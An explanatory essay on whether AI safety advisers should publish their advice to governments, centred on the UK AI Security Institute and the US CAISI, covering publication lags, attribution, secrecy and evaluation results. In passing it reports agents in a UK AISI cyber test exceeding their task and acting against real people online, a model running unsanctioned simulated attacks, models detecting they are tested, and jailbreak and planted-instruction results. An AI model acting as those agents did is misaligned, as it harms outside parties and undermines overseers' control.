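# Should AI safety advisers publish the advice they give governments?

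## What advisers tell governments and what publishing it means

AI safety advisers are people and bodies that give governments technical findings or recommendations about the risks of artificial intelligence. Some work inside government, in testing institutes or close to ministers. Others sit on expert boards, or work for AI companies and safety groups that respond when a government asks for views. Much of their advice stays private. Central bankers and scientific committees had to decide whether to publish their advice long before AI safety advisers did. Publication lets outsiders check the advice and see whether ministers followed it. But advisers who publish may become less frank, lose access to ministers and companies, or reveal information that helps attackers.

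A private warning about AI gives a government time to prepare before newspapers and markets react, while a public one also reaches members of parliament, other governments and AI companies. Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell direct the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's testing and research body for AI. On 29 November 2026 they wrote to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham. The next day he quoted their conclusion to a parliamentary committee: they believed, "though remain highly uncertain", that AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reported that they had also told him there was no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. Burnham asked the institute to publish the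 letter that afternoon, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).

### Who advises, and what they hand over

A state testing institute produces its own evidence by running evaluations, which are structured tests of what an AI model can do or whether its safeguards hold. It focuses mainly on frontier models, those at or near the highest capability available at the time. The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* describes testing models under "deliberately permissive conditions", with access to the open internet and some safety filters off, partly to learn whether someone could misuse them for cyberattacks. The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the standards agency NIST that had been renamed CAISSI by November 2026.

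Expert boards mostly weigh existing evidence. The Science Media Centre says the independent scientific committees that advise British departments consist of university academics who advise on top of their day jobs. In the United States, President Trump has commissioned a report on AI risks from his Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

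Governments also take advice from individuals. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that one person would hold two posts, one at the testing institute and one as security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce. Outside companies and groups advise governments too, and often know things that no official can find out alone. Two days before he spoke to the committee, Burnham telephoned or met the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind and pressed them on what they were seeing in their own research.

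How freely advisers can publish depends on which of these positions they hold. A professor on a board can write an article, but an official usually needs permission. A company can choose what to publish about its own models and what to leave out.

"Publishing advice" can also refer to several kinds of document. A finding is a statement of fact or an estimate, such as a test result. A recommendation says what to do about it. LSE's *Speaking (Some) Truths to Power* illustrates the difference with a broken bicycle. A colleague who knows about bikes sees three ways to repair yours: a cheap one that will last six months, a moderately expensive one that will last at least three years, and a very expensive one that will also last only six months. If she just says "get the moderately expensive repair", she has decided for you how to trade money against a longer-lasting bike. The prices and lifespans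 are findings, and the choice of repair is yours. The boundary is not perfectly sharp, though, because the third repair costs more than the first and fails just as soon, so an adviser could leave it off the list without imposing her values on anyone.

An AI model's evaluation score is a finding, while "delay the release" is a recommendation. The recommendation depends on the score and on a judgment about how much risk is worth how much benefit, and ministers may reasonably see that judgment as theirs to make. Publishing the recommendation can be more awkward for both adviser and minister because it can expose a disagreement between them, while publishing the score mainly leads to technical checking.

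Advisers who meet as a group also leave a record of how they reached their view and who disagreed. This may be minutes (an edited summary of the meeting) or a transcript (what was said, word for word). The British code of practice for science advisory councils asks for timely publication of papers and minutes (Government Science and Engineering, *Improving the transparency of scientific evidence*, 2022), so it covers the advisers' reasoning as well as their conclusions.

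Companies, safety groups and members of the public write consultation responses when a government or a parliamentary committee invites views on a proposal. These responses are often published. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a House of Commons report on AI safety from the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, includes a list of the written evidence that the committee published. People who respond to an inquiry like that can expect strangers and competitors to read what they send, so their responses may differ from what they would have said in private.

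### What a publication rule has to settle

Any rule has to fix how much detail to release, how soon, with or without names, and on whose decision.

*Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) contains the most detailed scheme for AI testing bodies. It covers what the British and American institutes should share with a network of similar bodies abroad, which is a smaller audience than the public. Thurnherr proposes asking whether each piece of information could include sensitive or proprietary material from companies, and whether it could advance AI capabilities or raise national security risks if it leaked. If the answer to both questions is no, the institutes should share the information. If either answer is unclear, they should decide case by case. If either answer is clearly yes, they should withhold the information for now, though they might still pass it to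 a trusted ally.

Thurnherr would readily share evaluation standards, definitions of an AI incident and general testing software with allied institutes. Risk estimates, capability forecasts and detailed test methods are intermediate cases. Thurnherr would not share unreleased models, model weights or detailed reports of cyber incidents at AI companies. Anything withheld from allied institutes presumably should not be published either, but an institute might trust its counterparts with a test method that it would not make public.

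Her scheme also shows the importance of the publication lag, the time between giving advice and publishing it. Thurnherr would withhold the results of a pre-release evaluation until the model is released, because a leak could help the developer's competitors. After release, the same results move into the case-by-case group. The November letter was dated 29 November and published the next day, according to the government's page for it (AI Security Institute, 2026). A lag of years would protect more people and more secrets, but the advice would be published too late for anyone hoping to influence the decision.

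Attribution means naming the person who held each view. De Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), which the institute posted itself, names both directors, so readers know who answers for the advice but not whether their colleagues agreed. A board that publishes an unsigned summary may also hide whether its members agreed. Names matter most when advisers disagree, but that is also when advisers are most likely to want anonymity.

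In Britain, decisions about publishing advice can rest with the adviser or the recipient. Under *Principles of scientific advice to government* (2010), the government should publish independent advisers' scientific advice unless there are overriding reasons not to, such as national security or the risk of facilitating a crime. The advisory body decides the timing after discussing it with the government. But the principles exclude civil servants and other employed advisers. They probably don't cover UK AISI's staff, because it is a research organisation inside a government department. The letter was published because its recipient asked for it to be.

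If ministers choose which advice to publish, readers will see too much of the advice that suits ministers and will overestimate how often ministers and advisers agree. The letter supported the case Burnham was making to the committee that day, and a prime minister who wanted to play down the risks would have had less reason to release it. Leaving the choice entirely to advisers would also bias what gets published, since few advisers volunteer their mistakes.

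### How publication could produce accountability

The most direct benefit of publishing is that outsiders can find errors. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* makes this argument about company safety reports. OpenAI had published the tests it used to judge whether its o1-preview model could help someone make biological weapons. An independent analyst concluded that multiple-choice questions of that kind could not show whether the model met OpenAI's own definition of "high risk". The analyst could make that criticism only because OpenAI had disclosed what sort of test it used.

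The same goes for government advice. When UK AISI evaluated OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the model missed known safety violations in 19 percent of the transcripts it reviewed, according to *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026). It missed them in 51 percent when the transcripts included the chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it answers. This is surprising because one might expect extra information to help a reviewer. An outside researcher who wanted to check whether the result was real would need the transcripts, or at least the rule for counting a violation. Finding errors therefore requires a fair amount of detail, and readers with the skill and time to use it.

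Publication could also let legislators see where a decision departed from the advice, provided they get the recommendation while the decision is still open or at least recent. *Principles of scientific advice to government* says that ministers should publicly explain their policy decisions, particularly those that conflict with scientific advice, and that a minister who is inclined to reject a committee's advice should normally meet its chair first. Unless the advice is published, outsiders can't tell whether a decision conflicts with it. Publication may also affect how ministers decide. The Institute for Government, a British think tank, argues that publishing more civil service advice would encourage them to engage with evidence when making decisions, according to Civil Service World's *More civil service policy advice should be made public, think tank says*.

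Who publishes the advice matters. Research Money's *Science advice need not be taken, but it should be shown* reports that a group of Canadian researchers argued that only an independent body could ensure that the fisheries department represented its scientific advice completely and in public. If a department summarises its own scientists' advice, a legislator who compares its decision with that summary is relying on the department for both.

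Publishing advice might also help expose advisers' conflicts of interest. In September 2026 Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to the minister for AI about Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the Prime Minister. Clifford was taking a lobbying role with Anthropic while continuing to chair ARIA, a public body that funds research, much of it related to AI. In the letter, the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Onwurah called this "a clear conflict of interest" and asked what assessment the government had made. She did not suggest that Clifford's earlier advice had favoured anyone. To rule that out, an outsider would need to compare the advice he gave, published under his name, with a list of his interests. Publishing the advice would not provide that list, and Clifford's appointment came to light without the advice being published.

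Finally, publishing advice would give later inquiries a record to work from. After a disaster, investigators want to know what advisers knew, when they knew it and whether anyone dissented. Minutes and transcripts show this much better than a final recommendation. But they need not be public at the time, because an archive that opens after ten years would serve an inquiry with legal powers about as well as a website, provided that officials kept the papers.

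### What publication could cost

One argument against publication is that it makes advisers less candid, meaning less willing to state doubts, dissent and unwelcome conclusions to the person they advise. An adviser who tells a minister that there is a one-in-ten chance of a serious accident risks looking foolish to one person if the advice is private, but to everyone if it is published. The adviser may also be attacked by companies that dislike the estimate or campaigners who think it too low. Expecting this, the adviser leaves out the number or softens it until nobody could object. Economists who model experts' concern for their careers have found conditions under which this happens. The same worry underlies the deliberative process exemption to the US Freedom of Information Act, which lets agencies withhold advice that came before a decision.

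Advisers might also stay candid but stop writing things down, since a rule that covers letters and minutes does not cover phone calls. Conversations can easily leave no public record. The public knows, for example, that Burnham raised the pace of progress with the company heads, but has no document that shows what they replied.

This argument is hard to test because lost candor is hard to see. The published letter still contains De Zoete and Burnikell's phrase "highly uncertain", which might suggest that publication did little harm, but they may have expected publication and left out something harsher. One document isn't enough to tell which. Better evidence would come from comparing what a body's members said before and after it changed its publication rules. Even then, advisers who expect expert readers may check their work more carefully while also saying less of what they think, and counting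 hedges or disagreements would not separate the two effects.

Advisers who publish their advice could lose influence because of how governments respond. Published advice makes it harder for a minister to do something else. The minister may follow the advice, but may instead stop asking for it, ask only after the decision, or appoint people who will not cause embarrassment. The American testing centre illustrates the tension between closeness to government and independence. It had stopped publishing its research by November 2026, and two former government officials told the Associated Press that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to an office of the White House. ABC News reported that some critics feared officials would alter or mute the centre's findings, while others thought the arrangement could bring it more prominence and perhaps more money. An adviser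 who has the president's attention but does not publish may achieve more than one who publishes but gets no meetings. Such an adviser may also achieve nothing, and without publication outsiders would struggle to tell.

Testing institutes have to keep the goodwill of companies as well as ministers. Thurnherr warns that companies may withhold information from an institute that shares it too widely, unless the law compels them to hand it over. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists the lack of statutory powers for model access among the gaps in British regulation. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, described reports that both companies would deny UK AISI access to new models, the second such refusal by Anthropic within a month. The refusals show that companies can deny access, but not that publishing leads them to do so, because nothing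 in Kelly's account ties the refusals to anything the institute had published.

The security objection covers several harms, some of which UK AISI also cites as reasons for withholding results. Evaluators often need special methods to draw out a model's dangerous abilities, and Thurnherr points out that the same methods could help someone who wants to misuse it. Even without the methods, results may point an attacker towards a line of work that had not looked promising. Publishing either methods or results can also leak company secrets. A published test may stop working, because a developer can train a model to pass the known questions without making it any safer. Publishing the tasks could plausibly also make models more likely to suspect they are being tested, which Faisal reports GPT-6.2 Astra already did in 85 percent of runs in UK AISI's evaluation.

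The natural compromise is to publish the warning but withhold the details, as three American agencies did in December 2026. They announced that AI companies had told the government of discoveries affecting "the security of some cryptographic systems currently in use" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*), but added that there was no immediate and widespread threat. On the same day one of the agencies, the National Security Agency, urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to quantum-resistant encryption. Readers could not tell how serious the discoveries were. By the next day, outside experts were saying they had seen no evidence that AI had broken modern encryption (Geller, 2026, *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*). Anthropic and OpenAI then said in a joint statement that their unpublished research posed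 no "immediate threat to the public", though they still recommended a faster move to the new encryption (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'*). The details may well have been too dangerous to release, but without them the people the agencies wanted to act had to take the warning on trust, and some could not work out what they were being warned about.

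## What the UK AI Security Institute publishes and withholds

UK AISI has to choose how much detail to release almost every time it tests a model. It also has far more to disclose than its American counterpart. The British government has backed it with £360 million, while the American centre was due to receive about $10 million in 2026, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The institute publishes plenty of research and a growing number of test results, but very little of what it tells ministers, and it shares some findings only with the companies that built the models.

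### Open software, named results and private findings

The institute is most open about its software. In April 2024 it released Inspect, the program it uses to ask a model questions, give it tools and grade its answers. Other researchers can use Inspect to build the same kinds of tests. The institute added dozens of ready-made tests that November and parts of its engineering set-up in June 2026, according to *Updates on AISI's work*, an index of its posts. The index also lists a lot of ordinary research, such as studies of how chatbots persuade people and whether they misinform voters.

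The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, draws on two years of evaluations to show how AI capabilities are growing and how well safeguards are holding up. It covers models released between 2022 and October 2025, so it is more useful to a legislator asking whether a problem is getting worse than to a bank deciding whether to trust a model released last week.

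The institute has become more open about individual models over time. In May 2024 it published its first technical results without naming the models it had tested. Readers could learn that a leading model had weak safeguards but not which one, so no company had to answer for it. By that November the institute was naming models, starting with a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet that it and its American counterpart had tested before release. In 2026 it published results for several named models, including the Chinese model Kimi K3, which it assessed with the American centre. It published its findings on Anthropic's Mythos six days after the company announced the model, and The Star reported that security experts cited them widely.

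Some of these results were unwelcome to the companies. In September 2026 the institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. The institute depends on OpenAI's cooperation, so publishing this result is some evidence that it is willing to embarrass a company. But outsiders can't tell how often the institute has withheld results, because they can't see the unpublished ones.

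Other findings reach the public only through developers' reports on their own models, and developers can choose what to quote. If a company says it has fixed the three weaknesses UK AISI found, readers can't tell whether UK AISI also found a fourth.

The institute keeps its detailed test methods and most results from unreleased models private. The AI Safety Institute (2024), as it was then called, said it aimed to publish "a select portion" of its results. Unless it also lists the tests it has run, outsiders can't tell how large that portion is or whether the unpublished results are worse than the published ones.

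### Which secrets are worth keeping

In 2024, the institute gave two reasons for withholding information. It kept its methods confidential because someone who knew how the tests worked might manipulate them. It also restricted results that contained company secrets or sensitive information, including anything related to national security. These reasons justify withholding some details but not others.

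The AI Security Institute guards its test questions, model answers and marking rules, even from the companies it works with, because a developer could use any of them to cheat. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from October 2024, the institute said evaluators needed protections such as "non-logging guarantees", which are promises that a company will not record what the evaluator asks its model. The institute also wanted to work out how much it had to tell companies for them to trust and act on a result, without revealing its full method.

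A developer could do much less with the number of questions, their general subject or human experts' scores on the same test than with the questions themselves. The institute has published details like these without apparent trouble. In February 2024 it reported that language models' accuracy on 101 microbiology questions had risen from about 5 percent to 60 percent in two years. Nobody could use those figures to train a model to pass the test, but they also don't show whether the questions were any good, and bad questions are a common reason that tests mislead.

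The institute could publish more without spoiling its tests. It tunes its methods on one set of tasks and scores models on another, so it could probably publish some of the tuning tasks, provided they were not dangerous in themselves. It also writes and approves a plan before each test, including the marking scheme and the general form of the results. If it published the plan afterwards with the questions removed, outsiders could check whether it had changed its criteria after seeing how the model did.

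The institute has released whole tests, including one that measures whether AI agents can break out of the sealed environments they run in, and developers can train on them. Its 2024 statement that it keeps its methods confidential therefore overstates how much it withholds. The case for secrecy applies mainly to the tests it still uses to judge new models.

Attackers would be more interested in how evaluators bring out a model's dangerous abilities, for example with specially written prompts or extra training, and in how they break its safeguards. Evaluators also map out how someone could use an ability to cause real harm. The institute says this often requires highly sensitive information about particular routes to harm and the people who might take them. The case for withholding this material remains strong after the model is released, because a method that works on one model may well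 work on the next.

The institute sometimes publishes attacks. In February 2026 it introduced an automated technique for producing universal jailbreaks, which are inputs that defeat a model's safeguards across many kinds of request. Disclosing an attack can help other developers defend against it, especially if they have had time to prepare. Security researchers who find a flaw in ordinary software usually tell the manufacturer first and publish later, and in September 2025 the institute and the National Cyber Security Centre examined how far the same practice could work for AI safeguards. Delaying publication by, say, 90 days makes sense if the developer can fix the flaw, but only postpones the problem if no fix exists.

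Before a model is released, the institute limits each test to a named list of staff and uses code names for the company and the test. After release, the commercial reason for keeping the model's scores secret mostly disappears.

Some details, such as how long the institute had to test a model, would help neither someone trying to cheat on the tests nor an attacker. The institute says a good evaluation needs enough time, a version of the model trained only to be helpful, and the ability to turn safeguards off. Its lightest tests take a few days, while its most thorough can take several weeks. A reader who sees that a model did nothing alarming needs to know whether the institute had three days with it or six weeks. Publishing the testing time would embarrass a company that had allowed only three days, but it is hard to see what other harm it would do.

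The institute could reply that it must avoid embarrassing companies while its access to their models depends on voluntary agreements between the government and developers such as Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere. This is a serious argument, but it concerns bargaining power rather than security, and it would be much weaker if Parliament gave the institute a right to test models. When the institute withholds something, it would help to know whether it does so to avoid helping attackers or to keep its access.

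### Checking tests without publishing them

Another testing institute could check a method that is too sensitive to publish. UK AISI belongs to a ten-member international network, which completed its first guide to good practice in July 2026 and published it (AI Security Institute, *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*, 2026). Common standards could also spare companies from conflicting demands in different countries. Thurnherr argues that they could make it harder for developers to move to wherever the rules are weakest.

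She also warns of a research "monoculture", in which institutes all depend on the same results because they avoid repeating one another's work. A second institute that reran a secret test would catch mistakes in the marking but would be less likely to notice that the test measures the wrong thing. To check for that, it would do better to design its own test of the same ability and compare the results. Neither kind of check would give legislators anything to read, but they could at least be told that one had taken place.

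### Advice to ministers

The institute publishes recommendations meant for companies. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, published on 12 October 2026, sets out the technical practices that the institute thought AI developers most urgently needed. The institute added that it was not seeking to make them compulsory. Its advice to ministers is mostly private, though the Prime Minister chose to make an exception for the letter of 29 November. So the public can see what the institute would like companies to do voluntarily, but usually can't see whether it has advised ministers to require it.

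Jade Leung's career shows how close the institute has been to the people it advises. She was its chief technology officer by May 2024, and in August 2025 she also became the Prime Minister's AI adviser. As adviser, she reported directly to the Prime Minister and the science secretary, according to the UK government's *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister’s AI adviser*. She left both jobs at the end of September 2026 for personal reasons. She then took up her present posts at the institute and the AI Taskforce, alongside a part-time fellowship at Stanford's Hoover Institution, the Cabinet Office announced.

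The public could see much more of her technical job than of her advisory one. The institute published a great deal of research while she was its technology chief, though readers couldn't always tell which parts she had directed. The government's announcements about her advisory job describe the role and include some praise from ministers, but none of her advice. The role covered economic growth as well as risk. The AI minister credited her with a deal between Britain and Ukraine and with setting up AI Growth Zones.

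Leung's holding both jobs may have helped test results reach the Prime Minister quickly. It may also have left her alone to weigh the institute's warnings against the government's hopes for growth before anyone else heard them. There is no sign that she softened the warnings, but outsiders had no way to check, and her new posts raise the same problem.

Even less is public about the institute's External Advisory Board. In May 2024 the institute said the board's members included the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Anne Keast-Butler, the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. There appears to be no public record of the board's minutes, or of anyone requesting them under the Freedom of Information Act 2000, which lets people ask for official records, though someone may have asked without the request becoming public.

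People have used that law to ask the institute's parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), about the institute's other activities. In September 2024 the department released some information about a conference the institute was planning in San Francisco, according to DSIT's *FOI2024-00412* (2024). DSIT (2024) also gave a partial answer to a request for the interests that Matt Clifford and another adviser had declared. The department publishes the outside interests of the institute's chair in *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests*. It is easier to find out which advisers might have a conflict of interest than what advice they gave.

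A request for the board's full minutes would probably fail in part. The law exempts information that GCHQ supplied or that relates to the agency, and departments can withhold material about policy they are still forming if the public interest favours secrecy. Neither exemption obviously justifies withholding meeting dates or the entire agenda.

Other British advisory boards on AI have published records of their meetings. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (2023), a government body, released minutes of its advisory board's last meeting that named those present, even though a minister attended for one item. The Government Digital Service, which belongs to the same department as UK AISI, publishes summaries of its AI panel's meetings (*GDS Responsible AI Advisory Panel*, 2026). These boards presumably discuss fewer secrets than one that includes the head of GCHQ, so they are a better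 precedent for publishing short summaries than for publishing full minutes.

### The institute reports its own failure

On 28 July 2026, UK AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving its systems during a cyber evaluation. The institute was testing AI agents, which are models that work through many steps on their own, and some had gone beyond their task and taken potentially harmful actions against real people and organisations on the internet. Staff stopped the tests within an hour of the alert, and the institute's investigation found no resulting real-world harm.

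The institute published its account on Tuesday 4 August, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026). A one-week lag is short, given that staff first had to review 122 test runs and warn GitHub, the software-sharing site where much of the activity took place.

The AI Security Institute named the two models involved, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Agents overstepped in 10 of the 122 runs. One of those runs used GPT-5.6 Sol, which leaves 9 of the 43 runs with Mythos 5, or about one in five. That rate would be a poor guide to how Mythos 5 behaves in ordinary use, because the institute had switched off some safeguards. The runs were also not independent, since later agents found and reused things that an earlier one had left online. Readers can calculate the rate and see its limits because the institute published both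 the counts and the test conditions.

The institute also disclosed its own mistakes. It had allowed open internet access because the risk seemed acceptable with earlier models, and had not revisited that judgment quickly enough as models improved. It had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran. In some runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to believe that it had to go out of bounds to solve the task. The institute also called itself a capable organisation with strong safety practices. Readers can compare that description with the fact that a volunteer or employee on the targeted software project, rather than anyone at the institute, caught the most serious attempt.

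The institute paused its riskiest cyber evaluations and promised tighter controls on internet access, live monitoring and better test design. On 1 October it reported in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AI Security Institute, 2026) that it had made these changes and could resume most of its evaluations. Three weeks later, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (AI Security Institute, 2026) examined why Mythos 5 had acted as it did and noted that Anthropic had carried out its own analysis. In August the institute had said it intended to have METR, an independent AI evaluator, review the incident. Its index of posts to late October includes both follow-ups but no METR review, so the public was still relying largely on the institute's own account of the repairs.

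This was a good disclosure, and other testing bodies could copy it. It is weaker evidence that the institute would volunteer a failure nobody else knew about, because the story might well have come out anyway. The agents had acted on a public website, someone there had openly challenged one of them, and GitHub and other affected parties had to be told. The institute could have kept quiet much more easily if it had told ministers that a model was harmless and later discovered that its test had missed something.

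### Whether companies act on what they are told

The main argument for telling companies about weaknesses privately is that they can fix them before attackers find out. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* says that findings from the institute's tests help strengthen safeguards. That may be true, but the government has an interest in saying so, and outsiders can't check whether a weakness was fixed if they were never told about it.

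There is better evidence about published findings. For the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, released in November 2026, Stephen Casper and three colleagues reviewed 449 evaluation reports from government institutes, academics and other evaluators. They picked out 211 findings of possible safety hazards involving identifiable models or developers, of which 179 met their criteria for significant risk. For 154 of the 179, or 86 percent, they found no specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly documented. They found some effect on government policy for 40 of the 211, and only one case involved binding action.

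Companies may have acted on some of the 86 percent of warnings with no recorded response. A response counted only if the company announced a particular change, such as a new safeguard, and credited the finding for it, so a developer who fixed the problem quietly would count as having done nothing. The sample also contains only published findings, so it does not directly measure what private ones achieve.

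This weakens the idea that publication alone makes companies act. A private report can contain details too dangerous to publish, and it can arrive before release, when changes are easier. But it also puts less pressure on a company, which has less to fear from a confidential email than from public criticism. My guess is that private reports work fairly well for narrow technical faults that a developer wants to fix anyway, and badly when the remedy is to delay a launch or give up revenue.

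Some findings may not reach the developer at all. In 2024 the institute was still working out how to tell companies about results that might bear on national security.

The institute could settle part of this question by publishing each year how many serious weaknesses it had reported to each developer and how many of them its own retests showed the developer had fixed. It would not have to release the findings themselves. A developer that had fixed few of the weaknesses would be embarrassed, but the figures would give an attacker very little to work with.

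## The order to stop publishing US model evaluations

In June 2026, while UK AISI was publishing more about named models, White House officials reportedly told its American counterpart, CAISI, to stop publishing model evaluations. CAISI still published reports on Chinese models until September and was issuing guidance for AI developers in late November. But there is very little public information about what the US government has found out about American models, and this was already true before June.

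### Two reports on DeepSeek

In September 2025 CAISI compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the best American model solved over 20 percent more of the software and cyber tasks than DeepSeek's best. A common jailbreak got DeepSeek's most secure model to answer 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. Agents built on the same DeepSeek model were 12 times more likely than American frontier models to follow malicious instructions planted to derail them. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

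These are findings, but Howard Lutnick, the Commerce secretary, whose department includes NIST, came closer to a recommendation when he said in the same announcement that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". A reader could accept all the findings and still disagree with him. Jailbreaks pose little risk, for instance, to a firm that uses a DeepSeek model only to translate its own manuals.

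On 1 May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* put the open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computers, about eight months behind the best American models. In 2025 a comparable American model had cost 35 percent less than DeepSeek's best, but the report found that V4 was now cheaper than its closest American rival on five of seven benchmarks. CAISI would probably have left out that finding if it had only wanted to make American AI look good.

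DeepSeek's own figures put V4 level with American models that were only about two months old. CAISI published enough for readers to see where most of the difference between two months and eight came from. Its scores for V4 and for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, one of those two-month-old models, were:

| Test | Subject | Public test? | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierScience | Science | Yes | 74% | 72% |
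| GPQA-Diamond | Science | Yes | 90% | 91% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics | Yes | 97% | 92% |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | Yes | 96% | 95% |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | Yes | 96% | 94% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software | Yes | 74% | 79% |
| PortBench | Software | No | 44% | 60% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cyber | Yes | 32% (partly estimated) | 46% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract reasoning | No | 46% | 63% |

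CAISI combined the scores with a method that psychologists developed for exams. The method gives each model a single ability level, θ, and each task a difficulty level, δ. The model's chance of solving the task is σ(θ − δ), where σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. On the resulting scale, V4 got 800 points and Opus 4.6 got 999. If V4 had a 50 percent chance of solving a task, Opus 4.6 would have about a 76 percent chance.

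One objection is that a single ability level hides V4's uneven results across subjects. V4 beat Opus 4.6 on four of the five science and mathematics tests and came within a point of it on the fifth, so its deficit comes from the software, cyber and abstract reasoning tests. CAISI weighted its five subject areas equally, but V4's results in cyber and abstract reasoning each came from a single test. CAISI also ran only part of the cyber test on V4 and used the same statistical model to estimate the rest. Someone who wants help with chemistry could reasonably conclude that V4 is not behind Opus 4.6.

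CAISI's best reply is that it chose its tests before seeing the results, whereas DeepSeek chose which results to report. Developers also can't easily train on hidden questions, and V4 did badly on both hidden tests. But V4 also did badly on the cyber test, which is public, so it may just be weaker at some kinds of work. Outsiders can't settle this without seeing PortBench, which CAISI built and has not released. They can at least debate the question, because CAISI published its scores, weights and formula.

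### Forty evaluations that few people saw

Four days after the V4 report, CAISI announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST wrote in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that CAISI had "completed more than 40 such evaluations", some of them on models that were still unreleased. The public had seen hardly any of these evaluations.

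Since June 2025, when the centre took the name CAISI, every evaluation of a particular model on NIST's list of its publications has been of a Chinese model. Under President Biden, the centre and the British had published a joint test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. President Trump's AI Action Plan then directed CAISI to publish evaluations of Chinese models. So the centre had no regular series of public reports on American models for the June order to end.

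The companies' cooperation partly explains the secrecy. Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. But within a week, even the announcement of the agreements had disappeared. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reported that by 11 May the link led to an error message, and later redirected to CAISI's site. The Commerce Department gave no reason. Removing the page made it harder to find out what the companies had agreed to, though it hid no test results.

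### The June order

On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary process for companies to submit models for classified testing. The government gets up to 30 days with a model before the company releases it to other trusted partners, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026). The order put the process under the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA), and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which protects civilian networks. Commerce, CAISI's parent department, got only a consultative role. The NSA's director decides when to share the assessments with developers and researchers.

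A week later the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government put the executive order into effect. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, was one of those officials, according to Gizmodo's summary of the story, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. CAISI was expected to keep testing models and working with other agencies.

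The Journal relied on unnamed sources, and the White House mentioned only a "whole-of-government effort" in its statement to the paper, so it is hard to know how far the instruction went. A pause while the executive order is being implemented would be much easier to defend than an indefinite ban, but critics have mostly treated the instruction as a ban.

Within days of the order to stop publishing evaluations, on 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Brennan Center says this was apparently because another company had warned of a loophole in the models' restrictions. CAISI seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, but its evaluations had little influence on the decision, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. CAISI's results may have supported the ban,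 or they may have shown that the loophole was trivial. Members of Congress had no published evaluation they could use to check whether the department had followed its own experts.

### What kept coming out

CAISI continued to publish evaluations of Chinese models. It finished assessing GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Z.ai, on 8 July, and NIST published *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) on 17 July. CAISI found that the model, released in June, was about as capable overall as an American model from the previous December, and that it matched one from February on cyber tasks.

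Six days later, CAISI and UK AISI published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a model made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* reports that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 steps of a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, while the best American models averaged 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The testers also gave it 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never ran code of its own choosing, the most serious outcome, while the best models did so for about 20 of the 41 flaws.

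CAISI's report on the next Z.ai model, GLM-5.3, appeared on 17 September. According to Anthropic's analysis, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), CAISI ranked GLM-5.3 as the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

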